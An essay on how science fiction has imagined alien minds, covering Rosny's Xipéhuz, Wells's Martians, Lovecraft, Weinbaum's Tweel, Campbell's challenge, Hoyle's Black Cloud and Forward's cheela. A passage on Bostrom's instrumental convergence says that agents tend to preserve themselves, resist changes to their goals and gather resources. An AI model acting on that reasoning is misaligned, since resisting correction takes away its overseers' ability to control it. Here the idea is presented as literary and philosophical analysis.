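# Alien and incomprehensible minds in science fiction, from Stapledon to Blindsight

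## What it means for a mind to be alien, and the fiction before 1930

Aliens in science fiction are intelligent nonhuman beings, usually from another planet, and most are strange only in appearance. Edgar Rice Burroughs's *A Princess of Mars*, serialized in 1912, has green Martians with four arms and big tusks. One of their chiefs, Tars Tarkas, has a daughter he loves in secret and a ruler he hates, and readers can easily understand him. The Belgian-born writer J.-H. Rosny imagined creatures that are harder to understand in his 1887 novella *Les Xipéhuz*. They are glowing cones that kill almost every animal they can reach, burn the carcasses without eating them, and converse by tracing signs in light on one another's surfaces. A man who watches them for years never learns what most of their conversation is about.

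Fairly few writers, from Rosny in the 1880s to Peter Watts in *Blindsight* (2006), have tried to imagine minds that do not want, reason or feel as people do. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Aliens* counts this among the hardest things a science fiction writer can attempt. Part of the difficulty is that a mind can differ from ours in at least four ways, each of which can vary independently of the others.

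### Four kinds of difference

A mind differs from ours in motive when it wants things no human wants, or lacks wants that humans take for granted. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a clear example in 1984, which Nick Bostrom borrows in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the goals of artificial minds. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes the suffering hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone. Only his preference is odd, since he is conscious, plans competently, and can be explained in one sentence.

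A difference of reasoning means that a mind reaches its conclusions by steps, concepts or senses unlike ours. The narrator of Rosny's story *Un autre monde* (1895), a boy from the Dutch countryside, has such a mind. According to Harpold's *Other Kingdoms*, a review of the English editions, he sees most of our colours as grey and sees other colours that nobody else can. Wood and iron are translucent to him, but he can barely see through glass. He also talks too fast for anyone to follow, until a doctor records him on a phonograph and plays the recording back slowly. His wants turn out to be quite ordinary, and he ends the story with scientific work, a wife and a son.

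A mind is incomprehensible if humans cannot understand it, either in practice or, in the stronger form, in principle. The scribes who wrote the Cretan script Linear A more than three thousand years ago are an example of the weaker form. They had human wants and reasoning, but nobody can read what they wrote. Incomprehensibility in principle would remain no matter how much evidence we had. A dog likes warmth and food as its owner does, but it will never understand a mortgage, however long it watches. This stronger form is hard to separate from a difference in reasoning, because the dog fails to understand for lack of concepts, and lacking them also makes it reason somewhat differently.

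The last way a mind can be alien is to lack consciousness, so that it solves problems although there is nothing it is like to be it. Philosophers call the pure case a zombie, a being that wants, plans and talks exactly as a person does but has no experiences. They disagree about whether such a thing could exist. Fiction more often leaves open whether a being is conscious. In Rosny's *La Mort de la Terre* (1910), patches of iron-based life spread over a dying Earth and draw the iron from human blood. They would look much the same from the outside whether they were self-aware or only drifted by chemical reaction, and Harpold points out that nobody in the story seems to have worked out which is true.

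Anthropomorphism, the habit of explaining a non-human thing as if it had human thoughts and feelings, hides all four differences. Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, visible to anything with eyes, and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

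### Goals and intelligence

Two claims about motive recur in discussions of these stories, and both depend on the idea of a final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, who want it for what it buys, but it is a final goal for a miser who wants the coins themselves.

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, not wisdom. A mind could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. One objection is that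 a sufficiently intelligent being might see what is truly good and then want it. Bostrom replies that even if such moral facts exist, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a being could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This reply will not persuade a reader who thinks that planning well already requires that faculty.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. Whatever its goal, an agent can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, and usually a reason to gather resources. This is awkward for a storyteller, because a creature with a bizarre final goal would spend much of its time defending itself and collecting supplies, as one with ordinary ambitions would, and an observer might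 not notice the difference until late.

Bostrom adds that living aliens should be less strange than artificial minds. An evolved being will probably care about food, injury and offspring, and may well resent cheats if it lives in groups, whereas a designed mind need not care about any of these.

### What a story can show

A story can make a kind of mind conceivable if the writer describes it and works out what it would do, and the reader finds no contradiction. This is useful because people often hold assumptions about minds without noticing them, for example that great intelligence brings kindness, and one vivid counterexample is enough to reveal such an assumption.

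A story about an alien mind does not show that such a mind is possible. A novelist could write about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, and readers would follow the plot, although Euclid proved that no such number exists. The contradiction lies in details that the novelist never has to write down. Stories about alien minds also leave out such details. Rosny does not have to explain how a cone without eyes detects a man through a thicket. Even a mind that involves no contradiction might break the laws of physics, or be something that neither evolution nor any engineer would ever produce. Bostrom similarly limits his thesis to what is logically possible, and leaves open how hard it would be to give a powerful mind any particular goal.

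A human author cannot write from the point of view of a mind that no human could understand. The author can describe people trying and failing to understand it, but their failure looks the same whether the mind is impossible to understand in principle or only in practice.

### Rosny's crystals

Before the nineteenth century, writers hardly tried to imagine minds unlike ours. Johannes Kepler's moon-dwellers, in his *Somnium* (1634), plan towns and fortifications, and Cyrano de Bergerac's traveller meets intelligent birds in the Sun who put him on trial. The SF Encyclopedia connects the later change with Lamarck and Darwin. Once people thought of living things as fitted to their surroundings, they could ask what kinds of life other surroundings would produce. The French astronomer Camille Flammarion popularised the question from 1864, and one world he described has plants and animals made of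 silicon and magnesium.

*Les Xipéhuz* appeared in July 1887, in a collection called *L'Immolation*, according to the Belgian series Espace Nord (2025). Two brothers shared the name Rosny for some years, but Harpold credits this novella to the elder alone. He sets it a thousand years before Nineveh and Babylon. A nomad tribe walks into a forest clearing and finds a ring of bluish, translucent cones about half the bulk of a man, with cylinders and upright slabs among them, each with a blinding point of light near its base. The shapes attack and kill about two hundred warriors, but they largely spare the women and children and give up the chase at an invisible line. The priests take them for gods and sacrifice a stallion to them, and a second massacre follows.

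Then a recluse named Bakhoûn, who holds that people should believe only what measurement proves, moves to the edge of the forest and studies the shapes from a fast horse. His notes fill most of the novella. He finds that the cones, cylinders and slabs are one kind of creature, which changes its outline over a day. The invisible boundary moves outwards as their numbers grow, and he admits that he does not know why. He deciphers a few of their signs: one that they exchange before an attack, a summons, a call to a general meeting, and one that they use when they are discussing him. Other signs belong to what he calls a completely extra-human order of things, and he deciphers none of those. For years he watches an old Xipéhuz drill the young in making signs, hoping that a lesson for beginners will contain one idea simple enough for him to understand. He never finds one, and he blames his "poor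 faculties drowned in flesh".

The Xipéhuz are often recognizably human in character, although Harpold writes that they have no anthropomorphic qualities whatsoever. Bakhoûn reports friendships and hatreds among them, chatterers who interrupt one another, solitary ones, and some merciful enough to let animals go. He cannot tell an angry hue from a gentle one, but he is sure that they get angry. After he starts shooting arrows, one of them works out that the point of light is its weak spot and charges him with that side turned away, a tactic any soldier would understand. Much about them remains incomprehensible to him, including part of their talk, the law of the boundary and the reason for the killing.

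Blatz (2021) argues in *The Strange—and Strangely Familiar—World of 1800s Science Fiction Novella Les Xipéhuz* that the book represents an all-too-familiar colonial situation, in which translation is useless because the Xipéhuz threaten humanity's existence. If so, the failure to communicate comes from a war over land and has little to do with alien minds, and humans might have learned the Xipéhuz language in peacetime. Bakhoûn's years of patient study count against this reading, though he was shooting at the Xipéhuz for part of that time.

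The humans lose fifteen lives for each Xipéhuz they kill in the first battle, but they win and kill every Xipéhuz. Bakhoûn then sits alone at night beside the ruined forest and mourns them. The article *Facing the Science-Fictional Other* calls this sympathy unique among early science fiction authors and describes an unresolved conflict in Rosny's novella between one person's conscience and the survival of a species.

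### Wells's Martians

H. G. Wells gave the Martians of *The War of the Worlds*, a magazine serial in 1897 and a book in 1898, repulsive bodies but familiar human motives for war. They are bulbous, leathery creatures that drag themselves along on tentacles, and their minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of animals. In the opening chapter, "The Eve of the War", Mars is cooling and its oceans have shrunk to a third of its surface. Earth is warm, green and close by, and the Martians regard its inhabitants as inferior animals. War is their only escape from extinction. Wells compares them with the European settlers who, as he believed, had wiped out the Tasmanians in fifty years, and asks what right his readers have to complain.

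An astronomer in the same chapter puts the odds against anything manlike on Mars at a million to one, and he is right about anatomy. The Spectator's *An Invasion from Mars*, written in September 1897 while the serial was still running, called the invaders "Marsmen". *Inventing the Alien in Early Science Fiction* (Guynes-Vishniac, 2019) places Wells at one end of a spectrum of early aliens and Burroughs at the other, and describes Wells's Martians as seemingly untethered to human ideas of morality. The spectrum works well for bodies, but the two writers' aliens have similar motives, since the comparison with Tasmania only has force if the Martians are doing what people have done. Their superior intellect doesn't make the Martians mysterious either, because readers always know what they want, despite learning almost nothing about how they think.

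### Lovecraft's letter and "The Colour Out of Space"

American pulp magazines of the 1920s mostly followed Burroughs and filled the planets with near-humans, including princesses who married the heroes. H. P. Lovecraft, who sold horror stories to the pulp *Weird Tales*, objected to this in a letter of 5 July 1927 to its editor, Farnsworth Wright. He was resubmitting "The Call of Cthulhu", which Wright had rejected. In a passage reprinted in YogWiki's *Lovecraftian Philosophy*, he wrote that human laws, interests and emotions "have no validity or significance in the vast cosmos-at-large". He argued that to convey something truly from outside, a writer must forget that organic life, good and evil, or love and hate exist at all, and give human qualities only to the human characters.

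Later in the letter, which Branney and Leman of the H. P. Lovecraft Historical Society read in full on their podcast, Lovecraft makes fun of the Martian heroine who falls in love with the young man from Earth. He says that any interplanetary story of his own would have beings "obeying motives wholly alien to anything we know upon earth". How alien they were would depend on where they lived. Creatures from our solar system would be the least strange, and the strangest would come from gulfs where matter and energy might not exist. This grading is sensible, because Bostrom's expectation that evolved beings will care about food and injury applies to creatures from our solar system but not to a place with no organisms. But Lovecraft's advice is nearly all about what to leave out. He does not describe any alien motives, and he concedes that "Cthulhu" had only reached the edge of what he was after.

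He also mentions the only tale he had written that spring and summer, which *Amazing Stories* had accepted at once. He does not name it, but it must be "The Colour Out of Space", which the magazine published that September. A meteorite falls on a Massachusetts farm. University chemists cannot identify the material, which shows bands of colour unlike any in the known spectrum. It shrinks to nothing, but something has entered the ground and the well. The fruit grows huge and tastes foul, trees move on windless nights, the livestock turn grey and fall to pieces, and the family go mad or die. In the end the thing shoots up into the sky, and a remnant sinks back to the spot it rose from. The dying farmer, trying to describe it, says he "dun't know what it wants".

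Lovecraft keeps to his rule here, but as a result the reader has little reason to think the Colour is a mind. Witnesses see it feed, grow and leave. If instrumental convergence is right, an intelligent agent with almost any final goal might do the same, but so might a mould. The story leaves open whether the Colour reasons, has motives or is conscious. Wells's invaders have the opposite problem, because everything that shows they have minds also makes them familiar.

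Colavito, in *A Summary-Translation from the Theosophical Journal*, notes that *Les Xipéhuz* anticipates many of Lovecraft's themes. This resemblance is not evidence of influence. The SF Encyclopedia lists no English translation before 1968, and Lovecraft does not mention Rosny in the letter. The creatures also behave differently. The Xipéhuz single out warriors and do all they can to kill Bakhoûn, while the Colour seems to take people, cattle and cabbages alike.

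Lovecraft later loosened the rule. In *At the Mountains of Madness*, which he wrote in 1931, the star-headed Old Ones build cities, carve their history on the walls and fight their rebellious slaves, the shoggoths. The narrator at first finds the Old Ones monstrous but finally exclaims that they were men.

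## Weinbaum, Campbell and the magazine alien, 1934 to 1953

Stanley G. Weinbaum's "A Martian Odyssey", published in the American pulp magazine *Wonder Stories* in July 1934, features a Martian who is obviously intelligent but whose thinking no human in the story can follow. This was new, since Wells's Martians had clear minds and familiar wants, and Lovecraft's Colour was strange but may have had no mind at all. The story was Weinbaum's first published science fiction. Isaac Asimov later compared its effect on other writers to "an exploding grenade", in an essay quoted in Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*. Just over sixty keen fans voted it their favourite short story by a wide margin in a 1945 poll, according to *After Ten Years* (de la Ree and Moskowitz, 1945), a memorial booklet for Weinbaum.

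Weinbaum had read the science fiction magazines from their first issues and thought much of their contents careless. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in the booklet, he complained about the "ant-men, beetle-men" and similar creatures that filled them. His widow, Margaret, recalled that he kept a natural history book on his desk and often adapted an earthly animal to the conditions of another planet.

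### Four Martians

The hero, Dick Jarvis, is the chemist on the first expedition to Mars. His small rocket fails eight hundred miles from the main ship, and he starts walking back. Most of the story is his later account to his three crewmates, which the captain keeps interrupting to say that the Martians were simply mad.

Jarvis first sees Tweel in the grip of a creature with black, ropy arms that is trying to eat him. He notices a small bag hanging from Tweel's neck, takes it as a sign of intelligence, and shoots the attacker. Tweel looks roughly like an ostrich, with four-fingered hands and a flexible beak, and he travels in leaps of 150 feet that end with his beak stuck in the sand. Jarvis comes to believe that Tweel's brain is in his belly. Tweel can light a fire with one touch of a device like a glowing coal, and his pistol uses steam to shoot splinters of glass. When Jarvis points north,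 Tweel points south, but he goes north with Jarvis.

In the desert they find a line of hollow brick pyramids, the first about six inches high, all broken open at the top. They follow the line for hours as the pyramids get bigger, until they reach one ten feet high that is still closed. A grey, scaly animal shaped like a cask breaks out of it, with one arm, a mouth and a pointed tail. Every ten minutes it takes a brick out of its mouth and puts it on the ground. Jarvis works out that its chemistry is based on silicon as ours is based on carbon. We breathe out carbon dioxide, but the animal's equivalent waste is silicon dioxide, a solid, so it excretes bricks. When the bricks wall it in, it breaks out and starts again. Jarvis guesses that it has done this for half a million years, and he thinks it has no brain at all. Anyone who found only the pyramids would have assumed that somebody planned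 them.

The black arms belong to what Jarvis calls the dream-beast. He is walking, lonely and thinking about an entertainer he knows in New York, when he sees her under a tree, waving at him. Tweel holds him back and shoots her, and one of the black creatures lies dying in her place. The dream-beast catches its prey by making each victim see whatever that victim longs for. Jarvis doesn't know how it does this, and compares it to the deep-sea fish that lure other fish into their mouths. The comparison is a good one because such a fish wants only food and doesn't need to understand its victim's thoughts, and the dream-beast might not think at all.

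Jarvis finds the barrel creatures the hardest to understand, and Weinbaum never explains their behaviour. They have four legs, four arms, a ring of eyes and a skin like a drumhead on top, and they run in and out of a mud city pushing copper carts. When he blocks one's path and says "We are friends", it booms the phrase back and jabs at him with its cart. Others that never heard him then greet him with the same words, and he wonders whether they are all parts of one organism, which would make them a group mind, one mind made up of many linked individuals. After one tweaks his frostbitten nose, they all add "Ouch!" to the greeting. Inside the city they tip rubbish under a huge wheel that grinds it to powder. Now and then one calmly pushes itself under the wheel too, and another takes over its cart.

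The barrel creatures ignore both visitors for hours or days, then suddenly attack them. Jarvis admits the reason in the last lines of the story, when he takes from his pocket a glowing crystal that cured a wart on his thumb. He had stolen it from a pedestal beside the wheel. The attack is the only thing the creatures do that a reader can easily explain.

### A conversation with Tweel

On their first evening, Jarvis tries to teach Tweel some words. He points to himself and says "Dick", and Tweel says "Tick". Tweel's name for himself keeps changing, as do his words for everything else, so Jarvis never learns any of his language. Tweel picks up six or seven English words and is greatly amused that a word can mean the same thing twice in a row. They do better with arithmetic. Jarvis writes two plus two equals four in the sand and shows it with pebbles, and Tweel replies that three plus three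 equals six.

Next Jarvis draws a circle for the sun and adds Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. He points to the setting sun and then the circle, and indicates that he and Tweel are on Mars. Tweel correctly adds two moons to Mars and one to Earth. Jarvis then tries to show that he comes from Earth by pointing to it in the drawing, to himself, and to Earth shining overhead. Tweel gets very excited. He points to his middle and to Arcturus, to his head and to Spica, and to his feet and to half a dozen other stars. Then he jumps seventy-five feet into the air and lands on his beak in the exact centre of the drawn sun. Jarvis repeats the lesson, and it ends the same way.

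Everything up to the jump is good evidence of ability. Tweel recognised a diagram of the solar system, which he could not have expected a stranger to draw, and filled in what was missing. Jarvis also claims that Tweel's people must have telescopes, since they know that the Earth is the third planet and nobody can see Mercury from Mars with the naked eye. This doesn't follow, because Jarvis had drawn Mercury himself and shown Tweel which planet was Mars. Tweel needed to know only that the Earth is the next planet in towards the Sun.

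The jump looks like a reply, because Tweel makes it twice in response to the same lesson and hits the same spot both times, but neither Jarvis nor the reader can tell what it means. The captain suggests a religious rite. Jarvis thinks that "our minds simply looked at the world from different viewpoints", and that Tweel's viewpoint may be as true as his own.

Tweel later says complicated things with the little English he has. When Jarvis asks whether people built the pyramids, Tweel answers "No one-one-two. No two-two-four", which Jarvis takes to mean the builders cannot reason. Of the dream-beast he says "You one-one-two, he one-one-two", meaning it knows what you are thinking. He describes the barrel creatures as "One-one-two—yes!" and "two-two-four—no!" Jarvis decides their intelligence lies outside our logic, but he admits Tweel may only have meant they are a bit dim. The pyramid animal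 and the dream-beast turn out much as Jarvis expected, so he probably understood Tweel in those cases, but the story never settles what Tweel meant about the barrel creatures.

Tweel's motives are much easier to understand than his reasoning. When the barrel creatures corner him and Jarvis between two mounds, Tweel could escape with one leap, but he stays and fights beside Jarvis, who saved his life. Jarvis calls him a man, but feels that this is hardly a compliment.

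Weinbaum tried the opposite combination in "The Lotus Eaters", which *Astounding Stories* published in April 1935. Its Venusian plant is far cleverer than any human and discusses science in excellent English. Less intelligent animals are eating its species to extinction. The SF Encyclopedia attributes this to the plant's inability to defend itself, but in the story the plant also has no wish to survive and calmly accepts what is happening. The plant is an exception to instrumental convergence, because it doesn't seem to have any goal that its own death would frustrate.

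### Campbell's challenge

John W. Campbell edited *Astounding* from late 1937 until his death in 1971, and had more influence on American science fiction than any other editor of his time. He is supposed to have challenged his authors to write a creature that thinks as well as a man, or better, but not like a man, and science fiction writers often repeat the challenge.

The challenge separates ability, meaning which problems a creature can solve, from manner, meaning how it solves them. Two chess players can be equally strong even if one calculates every line and the other relies on a feeling for the position. Most clever aliens in the pulps had more ability than humans but the same manner, so they were in effect human geniuses in alien bodies. The challenge sets no condition on motive, so Tweel can meet it despite his very human loyalty.

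The two requirements also conflict. A writer can show that an alien thinks well only by giving it a task that readers understand, and the more strangely it thinks, the fewer such tasks there are. Weinbaum chose fire-lighting, astronomy and weapons, which pose much the same problems on Mars as on Earth.

Campbell may never have put the challenge in print. Posters tried to trace it in *Help with John W. Campbell quote*, a 2015 thread on the Straight Dope message board. One found that Theodore Sturgeon credits Campbell with the line in his introduction to an English edition of the Strugatsky brothers' *Roadside Picnic*. Another remembered reading it in Asimov's introduction to *The Best of Stanley G. Weinbaum*, where Asimov applied it to Tweel. The bibliographic site Author Wars dates Asimov's essay, *Introduction: The Second Nova*, to April 1974 and Sturgeon's introduction to 1977, so both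 came out after Campbell's death. Nobody in the thread found an older source.

Asimov and Sturgeon are fairly good witnesses, since the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Campbell, John W, Jr* lists both among the writers Campbell had discovered by 1939. But they were remembering conversations from decades earlier, and the wording may be theirs. Campbell's own version may be in an editorial called "Postulate an Alien Who--", which Author Wars lists under January 1953.

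Tweel met Campbell's challenge only in retrospect, though people often tell the story as if Weinbaum had been answering it. An old copy of the Wikipedia article *A Martian Odyssey* calls Tweel arguably the first character who satisfied the challenge. But Weinbaum died on 14 December 1935, nearly two years before Campbell took over *Astounding* from F. Orlin Tremaine. SF Magazines' *Astounding Stories v20n02, October 1937*, a review of an issue from the changeover, presumes that Tremaine had bought all the stories in it. "A Martian Odyssey" had also appeared in a rival magazine.

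Tweel may instead have inspired Campbell's challenge. Campbell certainly knew Weinbaum's work. According to an account that de la Ree and Moskowitz printed, he rejected an unpublished Weinbaum novel, calling it "nicely written", as usual, but too sexually frank for a magazine. No document before Asimov's essay connects the challenge with Tweel.

### How far the magazines met the challenge

Campbell's own best-known story, "Who Goes There?", came out in *Astounding* in August 1938 under the name Don A. Stuart. Men at an Antarctic base thaw out a creature that can absorb a living thing and become a copy of it. It is at least as intelligent as a man, and its imitations talk and behave so much like the men they have replaced that nobody can tell them apart. Campbell never shows whether the creature has its own way of thinking, and the men beat it without finding out. They reason that every part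 of it, even a blood sample, is a separate animal that will try to save itself, so they touch each man's blood with a hot wire and see whose blood recoils. The test relies on the creature's will to survive, the trait it most clearly shares with people.

Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (May 1945) gave its name to stories about the first meeting between humans and another intelligent species. A human ship and an alien ship meet in the Crab Nebula. Neither crew dares to go home, in case the other follows and attacks, or to let the other leave. They eventually swap ships, after removing anything that could lead back to either home planet. The aliens breathe through gills and talk by radio waves, but one of them trades dirty jokes with a young human officer. The bargain works because both crews worry about the same things and can predict what the other will accept.

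The Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov replied with "Cor Serpentis" (1959). According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *First Contact*, he blamed such suspicion on capitalism and argued that any society able to build starships must have outgrown it and would expect the same of anyone it met. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by which a species of brilliant engineers could still be hostile. Yefremov's aliens are as predictable as Leinster's, because both writers assume that advanced minds become alike and disagree only about what they become.

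A few writers went further. In P. Schuyler Miller's "The Cave" (January 1943), a man shelters from a Martian sandstorm among several native species, and dies because he fails to understand the rule of cooperation they all keep, though a reader can grasp it at once. Robert A. Heinlein's "Goldfish Bowl" (March 1942) is much less hopeful. According to a passage reprinted in *Astounding Quotes*, stories of war with aliens and stories of friendship with them both assume that nonhumans are "enough like us either to fight with us or talk to us". Heinlein's two heroes, imprisoned in a bare room, try to think of any way to prove their intelligence to a captor that may have caught them by accident, as we might scoop up a fish.

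The aliens in Fredric Brown's "The Waveries" (January 1945), the strangest in these stories, are electromagnetic waves drawn to Earth by our radio broadcasts. They feed on electricity, so people have to go back to horses and steam. They show no sign of understanding the broadcasts and never try to communicate. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the humans conclude that they will never know whether the waveries are sentient, because the two sides have no common ground. The waveries cannot meet Campbell's challenge because, though they are certainly unlike a man, nothing in the story shows that they think as well as one. Lovecraft's Colour leaves the reader with the same doubt.

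Hal Clement took the most trouble over his aliens' surroundings. *Mission of Gravity*, which *Astounding Science Fiction* serialized from April to July 1953, takes place on Mesklin, a planet that spins so fast that it has flattened into a disc. Gravity is three times the Earth's at the equator and nearly seven hundred times at the poles. The natives look like small centipedes. Near the poles a fall of a few inches would kill them, so they are terrified of heights, and also of standing under anything heavy. "Whirligig World", Clement's article printed with the third instalment in June, explains how he worked out the planet.

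Clement worked out the natives' fears carefully, but they reason in ways a human merchant would understand. Barlennan, a sea captain and trader, agrees to recover some lost instruments for the humans, hides his real aim for most of the journey, and then refuses to hand anything over until they agree to teach him science. The SF Encyclopedia remarks that despite their interesting bodies, Clement's aliens "still think very much like humans". Bostrom's view that evolved creatures will share many of our concerns is a partial defence of Clement, although it explains Barlennan's caution better than his skill at bargaining.

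Campbell's taste as an editor was partly to blame. According to Lester del Rey, quoted in a Strange Horizons article, Campbell told writers in 1938 that he wanted human reactions even from robot characters, because his readers were human. He also liked humans to come out on top. The SF Encyclopedia argues that this preference distorted the magazines' aliens for at least a decade. It is hard to reconcile with asking for a creature that thinks better than a man.

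Asimov disliked Campbell's preference for human superiority. According to one poster in a Straight Dope thread, he said Campbell expected the stories he bought to show that humanity had something that made it better than every other species. Asimov reportedly thought this was an extension of Campbell's mostly suppressed racism, and so he left aliens out of his stories for Campbell. This second-hand account overstates the case, since *Astounding* published Asimov's "Not Final!" (1941), which has hostile natives on Jupiter, and "Blind Alley" (1945), which is about an alien people dying out on a reservation. But in his Foundation stories, which Campbell began to publish in 1942, humans have settled millions of planets and never met another intelligent species.

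## Minds made of gas, nuclear matter and molecular tiles, 1957 to 1997

Hal Clement's Mesklinites have bodies suited to a strange planet, but their chemistry is more or less ordinary. Three later stories change the substrate, the physical material in which a mind exists. Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957) describes a thinking cloud of interstellar gas, and Robert L. Forward's *Dragon's Egg* (1980) describes creatures of nuclear matter living on a neutron star. In Greg Egan's "Wang's Carpets" (1995), which became part of his novel *Diaspora* (1997), the minds exist inside a floating sheet of carbohydrate. The British writer Olaf Stapledon had already described conscious, living stars in his novel *Star Maker* (1937), but Hoyle, Forward and Egan include enough physics or mathematics for a reader to check some of it.

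All three assume that something other than neurons could think. Many philosophers agree and hold functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Even under functionalism the material could matter, because materials differ in how fast they carry signals and in what they respond to around them.

### Hoyle's cloud

Hoyle, a Cambridge astronomer, said in 1971 that he wrote the novel to explore ideas that science could not yet investigate, according to *Fred Hoyle*, an online exhibition by St John's College, Cambridge. His Cloud is half a billion years old, as massive as Jupiter and as big as the orbit of Venus. It stops around the Sun to feed on its light, and the change in climate kills a large part of humanity before the Cloud knows that anyone is there. Scientists in an English country house repeatedly fail to predict its behaviour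 from physics and eventually conclude that it is alive.

The Cloud's brain consists of complex networks of molecules, and the Cloud can add to them when it wants more capacity, according to *The Black Cloud*, an entry in the astronomer David Darling's online encyclopedia. The physicist Freeman Dyson described how such a creature might work in an essay quoted in Message to Eagle's *Plasma Aliens Could Live Inside “Black Clouds”*. Electric and magnetic forces between neighbouring dust grains hold it together, and long-range electromagnetic signals take the place of nerves. Dyson also thought that a cloud with a fixed number of grains could enlarge its memory without limit by spreading out. Roughly, the arrangement of the grains holds the information, and a bigger space allows more arrangements.

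Spreading out delays signals within the Cloud. Light takes about twelve minutes to cross the orbit of Venus, whereas a nerve signal crosses a human brain in well under a second. A thought that needed the whole Cloud would be very slow, though a small part of the Cloud could think quickly.

Radio can also carry far more information than speech. Hoyle's hero, the astronomer Chris Kingsley, estimates that beings who communicate by radio could exchange in a hundredth of a second what takes people an hour to say. His colleague McNeil, a doctor, doubts that such beings would still be separate individuals. People stay separate partly because so little of what one person thinks reaches another. If McNeil is right, what the Cloud is made of may leave no definite answer to whether it is one mind or a group mind.

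After contact, the Cloud soon learns English. It tells the scientists that it did not expect to find animals with technical skills on a planet, because planets are "extreme outposts of life". Gravity on a solid surface limits how large an animal, and therefore its brain, can grow. Much of the body must also be muscle for movement and bone for protection. Food is scarce too, because building complex chemicals takes starlight and a planet catches very little of it. The Cloud claims to build these chemicals about ten billion times as fast as the whole surface of the Earth does.

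This figure is bold but not absurd. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a cloud that caught all of it would have to use it four or five times as efficiently as life on Earth does. Plants store well under one per cent of the light that reaches the planet, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The Cloud's general argument is weaker. The Cloud gives good reasons why something like itself could not live on a planet, but treats them as reasons to expect no intelligence there at all. People often make the same mistake when they assume that nothing intelligent could live in space because they could not.

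Darling's main objection to the Cloud is that matter between the stars is extremely thin. Particles meet so rarely that evolution there might take thousands or millions of times as long as on Earth, which is far longer than the universe has existed. Hoyle, however, rejected the Big Bang and believed that the universe had no beginning. When the scientists ask how the first cloud arose, the Cloud replies that there has never been a first one. This answer is consistent, but it depends on a cosmology that nearly all astronomers have since abandoned.

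The Cloud can explain physics to the scientists, but it finds emotions and the arts harder to discuss because its neurological structure is so different from theirs. When they play it a Beethoven piano sonata, it asks to hear the first part again thirty per cent faster, which is close to the speed Beethoven marked. Before it leaves, two of the scientists try to learn more of what it knows. The Cloud sends them visual signals meant to act directly on their brains, and both men die. Kingsley, the second to die, remarks that the gardener would have come through unharmed, which suggests that the danger came more from a clash between the Cloud's ideas and those already in a trained scientist's head than from the quantity of information.

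The deaths are the novel's best evidence that humans cannot understand the Cloud, but they show only a practical limit, that a human brain could not absorb its outlook by that method in a few days. The Cloud's motives are easy to understand. It feeds, reproduces and defends itself, and when several governments fire nuclear missiles at it, it sends them back, killing thousands of people, and takes no further revenge. It leaves because a neighbouring cloud has suddenly gone silent and it wants to find out why, as Kingsley would have done. Black Gate's *A Scientist’s Science Fiction Novel* judges that Hoyle depicts a truly alien intelligence "more or less successfully". That seems fair for the Cloud's body and perhaps for its emotions, but not for its curiosity.

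### Life on a neutron star

Forward, an American physicist, took the idea for *Dragon's Egg* from the astronomer Frank Drake. According to Darling's *life on a neutron star*, Drake imagined tiny creatures whose nuclei are bound directly together, without the electrons that surround atoms on Earth. Nuclear reactions are much faster than chemical ones, so these creatures would live about a million times faster than people. Nobody knows whether such "nuclear molecules" could exist or become complicated enough for life.

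Forward's star has half the mass of the Sun packed into a ball 20 kilometres across. It turns about five times a second, and gravity at its surface is 67 billion times the Earth's. In the novel's *Technical Appendix*, which he presents as extracts from an encyclopedia of 2064, Forward explains how the star's inhabitants, the cheela, are built. In ordinary matter, each nucleus has its own cloud of electrons, which keeps its neighbours at a distance, and atoms bond by exchanging or sharing those electrons. On the star, the nuclei share a sea of electrons and are close enough to exchange neutrons, which binds them into molecules.

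A cheela is a flat creature about five millimetres wide and half a millimetre high that weighs 70 kilograms. Forward reaches that weight by assuming a being as intelligent as a human must be about as complex, and so must contain about as many nuclei. The argument is weak because an elephant has many times more nuclei than a person, and most of them have nothing to do with thinking.

At a million times human speed, the cheela live through about 2,740 years in one human day, 114 years in an hour and nearly two years in a minute. Their nearest equivalent to a year is a great of turns, which is 144 rotations of the star, or 28.7 seconds. About 3,000 of these pass in a human day, although Forward's own timetable gives 2,500. A cheela spends about six minutes as a hatchling and fifteen as a worker, and can live for about 43 minutes, which corresponds to 82 years at this rate.

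The cheela's senses and some of their concepts follow from the physics. Their eyes are a tenth of a millimetre across, too small to form a sharp image with visible light, so they see mainly in ultraviolet. They speak by drumming on the crust. The magnetic field stretches everything, including measuring sticks, by up to ten times along its own direction, so measured distances depend on the direction of measurement. Forward says this slowed the development of the concept of length in cheela science. It is one of the few places where he makes the substrate affect how they reason.

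In most other ways the cheela are familiar. They have clans, swords, badges of rank and an empire, and they worship the Sun, the brightest star in their sky. Forward's timetable takes them from hand axes through farming and bronze to a stage he labels with Persia, Greece and Rome, so they repeat human history much faster. He says they feel about heights exactly as Clement's Mesklinites do.

### Talking across a difference of speed

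The humans orbiting the star understand what the cheela want, but can hardly talk to them because the cheela live so much faster. If a human takes ten seconds to answer a question, the wait lasts nearly four months for the cheela who asked it. While a human sleeps for eight hours, more than nine hundred years pass for the cheela, so a language the crew learned in the evening might have died out by morning.

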